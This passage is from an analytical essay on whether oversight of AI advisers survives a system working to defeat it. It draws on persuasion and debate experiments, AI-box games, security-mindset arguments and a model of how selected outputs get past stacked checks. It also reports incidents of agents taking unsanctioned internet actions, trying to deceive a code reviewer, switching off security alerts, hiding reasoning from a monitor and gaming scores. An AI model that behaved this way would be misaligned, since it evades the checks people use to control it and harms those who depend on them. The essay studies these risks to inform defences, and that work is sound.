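These effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The fading helps an organisation that reconsiders its decisions, but not if an officer makes an irreversible payment the same afternoon.

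A grants officer also differs from these participants in ways that could matter a great deal. They were online volunteers giving opinions they could change without consequence, or deciding what to do with a pound they had just been given. The officer has written criteria to follow, colleagues who may object and a reputation to lose. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test trained staff who had been warned that their adviser might be working against them.

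Their results give only hints about such staff. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, so knowledge may help a little. Learning that an AI wrote a message seems to help even less, since Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. But such a label is a much weaker warning than being told that an adviser may be lying.

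Other recent experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond British policy debates. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work in which conversations with AI changed people's voting preferences, increased or reduced their belief in conspiracy theories, and led them to buy products. They also cite evidence that a conversation can change opinions without changing behaviour to match, so we can't infer from the shifts in opinion how many officers would sign.

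### Shorter and slower messages

One experiment bears directly on output bandwidth. By default, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The researchers therefore added a version of the AI that roughly matched the debaters' message length and speed. They compared this version with 43 of the debaters, who had returned after eight hours of practice with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place.

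The restricted AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restriction reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, from roughly 14, and its output from about 1,900 words per conversation to about 350. Cutting more than 80% of the words therefore removed only about 30% of the persuasion.

The experiment therefore supports limits on length, although 350 words is far more than a low-bandwidth oracle could output. The researchers changed length and speed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

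The researchers' explanation is that a faster writer can fit in more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

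This evidence is correlational, so persuaders who made more claims may have differed in other ways. But it suggests that a reviewer can't rely on a feeling that something is wrong. An officer who finds a 50-page plan convincing may be reacting to how many factual claims it contains, whether or not they are true.

### Advisers who argue for the wrong answer

Choosing a wrong answer is a mistake in a way that agreeing with a policy isn't, so research on debate provides a cleaner test. In debate, a proposed way to supervise AI, two models argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which the judge hears a single adviser who is assigned the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a user deciding whether to accept one model's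 answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues asked judges questions about science-fiction stories the judges had not read. Advisers had the full story and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The same 19 people, mostly university debaters, took turns as advisers and judges, so every judge knew an adviser might be lying. Dishonest human advisers still deceived the judges 40% of the time. The judges were right 74% of the time overall, which implies about 88% with honest advisers if the two groups were the same size.

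When GPT-4 was the adviser, the pattern reversed. Judges were right 74% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 87% when it argued for the wrong one, because its arguments for wrong answers were so clumsy that they often revealed the right one.

That was reassuring in 2023, but it depended on the model being bad at deception. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. With other language models as judges, this kind of selection helped advisers arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones, so the judges became less accurate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also used models as judges, but let the adviser choose which answer to defend. The judges found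 the adviser equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not, so their agreement didn't indicate whether the answer was right.

Recent experiments with human judges are less encouraging than the early ones. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that a single adviser left people slightly less accurate than before, and made some of those who stayed wrong more confident. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. About half of their participants started with a false general belief about the subject. The table gives the share of human judges who were right without help and with it.

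| Experiment | One adviser, wrong half the time | Two opposing advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | About 50%, then 74% | About 50%, then 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | About 50%, then 80% | About 50%, then 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60%, then 78% | 60%, then 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 61.4%, then 60.0% | 63.2%, then 70.1% |
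| Carro and colleagues | 51.3%, then 48.8% | 41.3%, then 57.6% |

Even an adviser who was wrong half the time made judges considerably more accurate in the two early studies, but a single adviser did not improve judges' accuracy in the two later ones. Models improved over those years, but the studies also differ in other ways. Khan and colleagues selected their judges and gave them weeks of practice, whereas Carro and colleagues had each participant judge one exchange. Judges also had no reason to start with an opinion on the questions about stories.

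Genuine quotations probably explain part of the gap, because a judge who can trust a quotation has at least some information that the adviser didn't invent. When Khan and colleagues gave their model judges only the arguments, the judges were less accurate than with both arguments and quotations. With only the quotations, they did better than with both.

But the adviser still chose which quotations to show. Khan and colleagues reviewed the cases in which human judges with a single adviser reached the wrong answer. In 74% of them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. The judge had believed an adviser who offered no plausible evidence in only 14%. Most of these judges asked sensible questions, but they had difficulty telling an honest adviser who had no contrary evidence from a dishonest one who was hiding it, because neither produced any.

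Longer conversations don't always help the adviser. Khan and colleagues found that, with model judges, advisers defending wrong answers became less persuasive over as many as six rounds of questions. Human judges did about equally well whether they asked the questions themselves or read a finished exchange. Limiting the number of turns could therefore protect a judge from prolonged persuasion, but it could also remove the chance to expose a lie.

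### Games and a campaign

In the debate experiments, each judge makes one decision at a time, but in chess one bad decision can ruin many good ones. *Deception Chess*, a post on LessWrong, describes the first in a series of games. A human played against a chess computer with advice from three people, one honest and two deceptive. Someone else assigned the roles at random and told only the advisers. A handful of games is too few to provide an accuracy rate, but they illustrate a problem for anyone who checks advice repeatedly. A player who spots 95% of traps and meets one on each of 40 moves has only about a 13% chance of avoiding them all.

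Yudkowsky's AI-box games, which began in 2002, were even less formal. He played an AI confined to a text channel, and a volunteer played a gatekeeper who could win by refusing to release the AI throughout the game. He reported winning three of five games and kept the conversations secret. We can't estimate how often a gatekeeper would give in from five games between people, with no real AI to release, but the games are evidence against the confident claim that nobody would ever be talked into it.

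People can also become attached to a system through ordinary conversation, even if it never argues for a particular decision. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, including some who thought of GPT-4o as a friend, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. The protests are not evidence that GPT-4o tried to keep itself available. But its users pressured the company, so GPT-4o did not have to persuade the managers who made the decision. Experiments with one short conversation and one decision-maker can't measure this sort of influence.

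### What an approval is worth

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are good and honest and 100 are harmful and deceptive. If its officers did as well as the judges who faced human advisers in Michael and colleagues' experiment, they would approve about 792 of the good projects and 40 of the harmful ones. Harmful projects would make up just under 5% of approvals, compared with 10% of recommendations. That reduction would be well worth having if harmful projects only wasted money, but it would be nowhere near enough if one of them could start an epidemic.

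Those officers would have genuine documents to rely on. If they had only the model's arguments, as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the funder might learn almost nothing from their approval. I would put little weight on anyone's approval in that situation, however intelligent and careful they are, at least until somebody tests trained and forewarned staff against current models.

Adding a second adviser who argues the other side is the best-tested improvement. It raised accuracy in both recent experiments, but 42% of Carro and colleagues' judges still chose the wrong answer after hearing both sides. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, brought the share of right answers to 65%. Letting groups talk afterwards didn't improve accuracy further, so a committee might do better to collect written votes before it meets.

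Acting only on confident judgments also helps, though how much depends on the evidence. When Khan and colleagues' judges were at least 75% confident, as they were about two thirds of the questions, they were right 94% of the time. Carro and colleagues' judges were right only 74% of the time at the same level of confidence. Replacing the judges with a model does not easily solve the problem, since Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84% to 77% after input from a single adviser.

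*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a stricter rule, under which acceptance depends only on checks that the answer has passed, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. However convincing the case for a grant was, the officer would approve it only after, for example, a bank had confirmed the applicant's account and another laboratory had repeated the pilot experiment. The officer should choose these checks, because a model that chose them could submit only its true claims for checking, just as the dishonest advisers showed only the quotations that suited them.

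## Do these separations hold against a system that works to defeat them?

Suppose the officer picks three checks for every grant: a bank confirms the applicant's account, a second laboratory repeats the pilot experiment, and a lawyer reads the contract. After years of ordinary applications, the officer knows how often each check misses a bad one. Those figures are a good guide as long as the faults in an application are unrelated to the checks, but a very poor guide if the model recommends a bad project because it will pass all three.

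### Random faults and chosen faults

A reliable system keeps working when parts of it fail at random. Security is harder, because an opponent picks which part fails and when. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, illustrates the difference by comparing the programming of two computers. Murphy's computer, named after Murphy's law, suffers random errors. Satan's computer, a phrase from a paper by Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, contains an intelligent enemy who makes it fail in the worst way at the worst time.

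The blog post *Safety vs Security* repeats Schneier's example of a knife in a carry-on bag. If a passenger forgets the knife, it lies wherever it was left, and an X-ray machine can spot it. An attacker chooses a knife and places it so that the machine will miss it. An airport that tested its machines only on forgotten knives would overestimate how many deliberately hidden knives the machines catch.

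An adversary can find flaws that random inputs would almost never trigger. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote for MIRI, the organisation Karnofsky had criticised, imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input at a time. There are 2^8,000 possible inputs, or about 10^2,400. Suppose that 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. That is one input in 10^2,300, so a billion random inputs a second would not hit one before the end of the universe, but somebody who understands the program may still find one.

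Yudkowsky adds that optimisation matters more than the presence of an adversary. Any process that selects for a rare state will reach it far more often than would happen by chance, whether or not the process is adversarial.

Redundancy is a common protection against random faults, but it is much less useful against deliberate ones. Two aircraft engines rarely fail by chance on the same flight, but a saboteur would damage both. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Reliability and Security* (2004) attributes the general point to security researcher Crispin Cowan, who holds that the flaws attackers bring about need different protections.

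Testing has a similar limitation. If a check stops 3,000 randomly chosen harmful outputs in a row, we can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 of that kind. But it could still miss several among 10,000 such outputs, and a system that selects its outputs needs to find only one of them. Schneier on Security's *Why Computers Are Insecure* says that programmers develop nearly all software by trying it and fixing what breaks, and warns that "Satan's computer is hard to test". A model can also distort its test results by underperforming on purpose, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that anyone arguing that a model is too weak to do harm has to allow for that risk.

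### From one in 1,000 to 64%

With invented numbers for illustration, if three independent checks each stop nine in ten harmful outputs, one in 1,000 gets past all three. The swimming pool example uses the same multiplication, which works for accidental errors.

Now suppose that a model has N harmful outputs to choose from, that each has the same one-in-1,000 chance of being one the checks would miss, and that the model can tell which ones those are. It needs only one. The chance that at least one exists is

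1 − (1 − 0.001)^N

| Outputs to choose from | Bits | Accidental error passes three checks | Selected output passes three checks | Selected output passes four checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 | 0.1% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.1% | 64% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 0.1% | Over 99.99% | 63% |

The number of possible outputs doesn't affect whether an accidental error passes, because the model isn't choosing outputs for their chance of passing. If the model is choosing them that way, going from five bits of output to ten raises its chance of success about twentyfold.

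A fourth check of the same quality helps a good deal, but ten times as many outputs would cancel the benefit. Each such check therefore offsets about 3.3 bits of output (log2(10)). Offsetting all 25,000 bits of a funding plan would take more than 7,500 independent checks, and no funder has that many.

This calculation is too pessimistic. It assumes that all N outputs are harmful, but if people have reviewed a list of 1,024 answers, only ten harmful ones may remain. The chance that at least one of those ten would pass the checks is about 1%. The calculation also assumes that whether the checks catch one output is independent of whether they catch another. If the harmful outputs are so alike that the checks would catch either all of them or none, having more to choose from doesn't help the model, and the chance stays at 0.1%.

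Perfect knowledge of the checks is another strong assumption, but a model doesn't need it to beat chance. Suppose that 0.1% of harmful outputs would pass, and that the model recognises all of these but also mistakes 1% of the others for outputs that would pass. About 9% of the outputs it expects to pass would then do so. With enough outputs to choose from, the model would get a harmful output through 91 times as often as it would by choosing at random.

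People can make a check harder to predict by making part of it random. If a funder randomly picks one grant in ten for a full audit after the model has made its recommendations, every harmful grant has a 10% chance of being audited, however well the model understands the auditors.

The calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that the three checks are independent. If a shared weakness defeats all three for 2% of harmful outputs, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one of 32 outputs passes rises from 3% to about half. MIRI's dialogue describes an amateur who invents 20 secret codes and applies them in sequence, confident that nobody could break every one. An intern at the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, breaks the whole stack in an afternoon. The amateur made the same kind of mistake 20 times, so anyone who could break one code could break the rest.

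### Three measures, three sources of harm

Limiting output bandwidth, lengthening the causal path and adding human deliberation protect against different things.

| Measure | Accidental error | Adversarial system | User who wants the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low output bandwidth | Mixed: people can prepare for every answer, but a bare answer contains no reasoning to check | Strong for one answer from a reviewed list, because the system has little to choose from; weaker when answers combine | Weak unless somebody counts the questions, because the user can keep asking |
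| Long causal path | Strong if it includes independent checks, because a random error rarely gets past all of them | Weak as a barrier, because the system can choose an output that survives every step; still useful for noticing trouble | Depends on who controls the steps, because users will push through their own |
| Human deliberation | Strong if the person has time and can check the answer; weak for hundreds of quick approvals | Strong if the person can verify the answer whoever wrote it; weak if the person depends on the system's arguments | None if the user is the one who decides; useful if somebody else must agree |

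Low bandwidth is the only one of the three that reduces N, the number of outputs a system can choose from. A reviewed list also lets people examine the answers before the system chooses one, and they can take a year to review 32 answers. Someone who reviews an answer after the system has chosen it may be reviewing the one that is hardest to judge. People lose the list's protection if they combine answers they reviewed separately, as with Armstrong and O'Rourke's two oracles.

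MIRI's dialogue recommends a reviewed list for agents too. Operators should list the methods a system may use, rather than those it may not, and the system should wait for approval instead of carrying on until somebody objects. Waiting for approval corresponds to level 5 rather than level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. It removes the need for people to be quick and attentive, but it doesn't make them better judges of what they approve.

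A long causal path offers much less protection when someone chooses the output to defeat it. Wrong instructions tend to fail in the laboratory, as they did for some beginners in the trial by Hong and colleagues, but an adversarial system could give instructions that work and produce something other than what the user wanted. Every physical step would succeed, so only testing the product against what the user asked for would reveal the difference.

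But each step also gives people a chance to notice a problem. Suppose a process has ten steps and people have a 5% chance of spotting an error at each. They will spot about 40% of errors. If a system chooses its outputs so carefully that the chance falls to 1% per step, they will still spot nearly 10%, compared with 1% if there were only one step. This assumes that the chance of spotting an error at each step is independent of the others, and that somebody can act on what they notice.

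Deliberation protects best when people can verify the answer without trusting its author, as with a formal proof. For most other decisions, people rely partly on what the system tells them, and the debate experiments show how badly judges can do with a single adviser.

A user who wants to cause harm can keep asking and select the harmful answers, even if the model doesn't select for harm. Suppose a model refuses 99 harmful requests in 100, independently each time. A user who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. A company would do more to prevent this by cutting the user off after the first few refusals than by shortening the model's answers. As with the officer who wanted to fund a friend's laboratory, someone other than the user also has to make the decision.

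### Do current models work against their checks?

The illustration gives 0.1% for accidental errors and 64% for an adversarial system with 1,024 outputs, so it matters a great deal which kind of system people are using. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* separates misbehaviour from bugs and lack of ability by whether the model intentionally pursued goals contrary to its developer's. The distinction is sensible, but nobody can observe an intention directly.

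*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research that claims current models are "scheming". It argues that a single striking transcript may reflect random variation provoked by one unusual situation, so researchers have to measure how often the behaviour occurs. It gives the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. One wrong call could be cheating or bad eyesight, but ten in the player's own favour would be much stronger evidence of cheating. If honest mistakes were equally likely to go either way, all ten would favour the player only about once in 1,024 times.

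Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something like this on a large scale. They asked models the same questions at least 30 times each and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. If the right answer is 100, a model that always outputs 90 has a squared error of 100, all from bias. A model that outputs 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, all from variance. Averaging several answers would reduce the second model's error but not the first's.

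Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of models' error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

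If that is right, redundancy will deal with many failures, because a random error seldom happens twice. But the split between bias and variance does not quite match the split between adversarial and accidental failures. A model that has learned a wrong date for a battle will repeat it every time, which is bias without any selection. The models in the tests also had to answer questions, repair programs and solve a simple optimisation problem, but they did not have to get anything past a reviewer. The language models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, date from 2025, and developers have released far more capable ones since.

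More recent evidence comes from an accident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the code's reviewer. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

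Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to complete the task AISI had given it, and had no other aim that AISI could identify. It was still adversarial by the definition used here, because it chose its outputs to get past a person's check and do something its users would reject.

It is hard to tell from this how often agents behave this way elsewhere. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, though agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it. AISI can't yet say how far the agent thought it was in a fictional test. The 19 actions also came from a few connected episodes, so they are weaker evidence than 19 separate ones would be.

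Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports two researchers' interpretations of the incident. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute sees it as an old problem, in which a system finds an unexpected shortcut to the goal people gave it. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says, and she thinks the more immediate danger is people who deliberately equip agents to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wants people to take the incident extremely seriously. He suspects such behaviour is hard to fix, because developers have enormous financial incentives to prevent it and have not managed to.

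Mitchell and Hobbhahn disagree mostly about blame and urgency. A system that gets past a reviewer because its task was badly specified is as much of a problem for the reviewer as one with plans of its own.

Other reports mix errors and apparent deception. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects incidents from real use, includes coding agents that deleted live databases, removed users' files and corrupted programs. It also includes possible cases of a model concealing its reasoning from a second model that was meant to summarise it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced six reports of concerning behaviour over the previous six months in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. These included attempts to evade oversight, invented data and files uploaded without the user's consent, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Cases*. Such collections show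 that these incidents happen, but not how often, because they don't count the harmless sessions.

An innocent mistake can also remove a safeguard. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company uses fixed tests, monitoring, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説*, a Japanese summary of it, mentions an agent inside OpenAI whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts. It may have only misread the instruction, but the company was as exposed as if the agent had meant to disable the alerts. The summary also reports that more capable models increasingly notice when they are being tested, so good test results may not carry over to real use.

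The answer varies widely by model. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives figures from the security company Gray Swan on how often models pursued a high score instead of doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two Claude models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan also measured how often hostile instructions in a prompt changed a model's behaviour. They succeeded 2.3% and 2.5% of the time against two of Google's newer models, and 94.3% of the time against one of Nvidia's. To know which risk to plan for, a funder would have to check the figures for the model it uses, and check again after every upgrade.

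### The dispute over false assurance

MIRI's dialogue argues against relying on safeguards that a capable adversary could defeat. It calls for a main line of defence that simply works, not "a series of weaker fences that you think might maybe work". Its model is how careful programmers protect passwords. They never store the passwords at all, which is safer than encrypting the password file and hiding both the file and the key. The computer keeps only a scrambled version of each password, and checks a login by scrambling what the user types and comparing the two. Nobody can practically recover the original from the scrambled version, so a thief who steals the file still has no password to type in.

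For a funder, adding a fourth check to a model that can release money is like hiding the key, while never connecting the model to the bank is like not storing the password. In the dialogue, the idea applied to AI is that people should not run a search that will hurt them if it finds something and then rely on their defences to ensure that it finds nothing. In the calculation above, the chance that such a search finds something is 64%.

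Weak safeguards can also do harm by making people bolder. Suppose a funder lets a model handle 100 grants a year, and one in 100 is harmful. The funder adds a check that stops nine in ten accidental errors but none that the model has selected to pass it. Reassured, the funder lets the model handle 1,000 grants a year. About one harmful grant a year still gets through if they are all accidental, but about ten do if the model is selecting them.

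Those who defend imperfect safeguards reply that most failures today are not caused by an adversary. Hägele and colleagues expect most future failures to be accidents too. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, questions the comparison with computer security. According to a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he observes that people do most things, including raising children, without a security mindset. He thinks training a model is more like these activities than like computer security, because no adversary opposes it to the same extent. But his argument is about training. A finished model that had learned to select outputs for their chance of passing a check would be an adversary to that check, however it had learned to do so.

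AI companies mostly rely on layers of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, calls the company's approach "defense in depth" and combines isolated test environments, alignment tests, monitoring, and protection against both misuse and misalignment. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI said it was creating more isolated environments, restricting internet access and spending much more on monitoring models' reasoning. Restricting access resembles not storing the password, since an agent can't misuse a connection it doesn't have, while monitoring is one of the fences.

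Even if adversarial outputs are rare, they can make up a large share of the failures that get past the checks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's models produce 10,000 harmful outputs in a year. Of these, 9,990 are accidental, and each of the other ten was selected from 1,024 possibilities. Without the checks, all 10,000 would get through. The three checks let through about ten of the accidental outputs and six of the selected ones. Selected outputs are therefore one in 1,000 of the harmful outputs but nearly 40% of those that get through.

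Both sides can find support in these figures. The checks were clearly worth having, but the share of harmful outputs they stopped, over 99.8%, makes them look much better against an adversary than they are. The six could also be far worse than the ten, because a system that selects an output for its effect will not usually pick a trivial one.

Delay and detection can stop an adversary that would probably get past any single check, because getting caught once can end the whole attempt. If a system has to take 20 separate actions to achieve something harmful, and each carries a 10% risk of detection, it will get through all 20 unnoticed only about 12% of the time. At AISI, a general security alarm went off on 28 July, and staff had stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, so an agent that needed only one irreversible action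 could have finished well before the alarm.

MIRI's dialogue accepts extra lines of defence behind the main one, as long as they don't make the system harder to understand or easier to attack. The disagreement is about whether to go ahead with only those extra defences. Going ahead is reasonable for a funder whose worst case is a wasted grant, because it can absorb a few losses and learn from them. But if a system's first successful attempt could kill a great many people, having caught every earlier attempt would be poor reassurance. AISI reported that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people staying vigilant rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.
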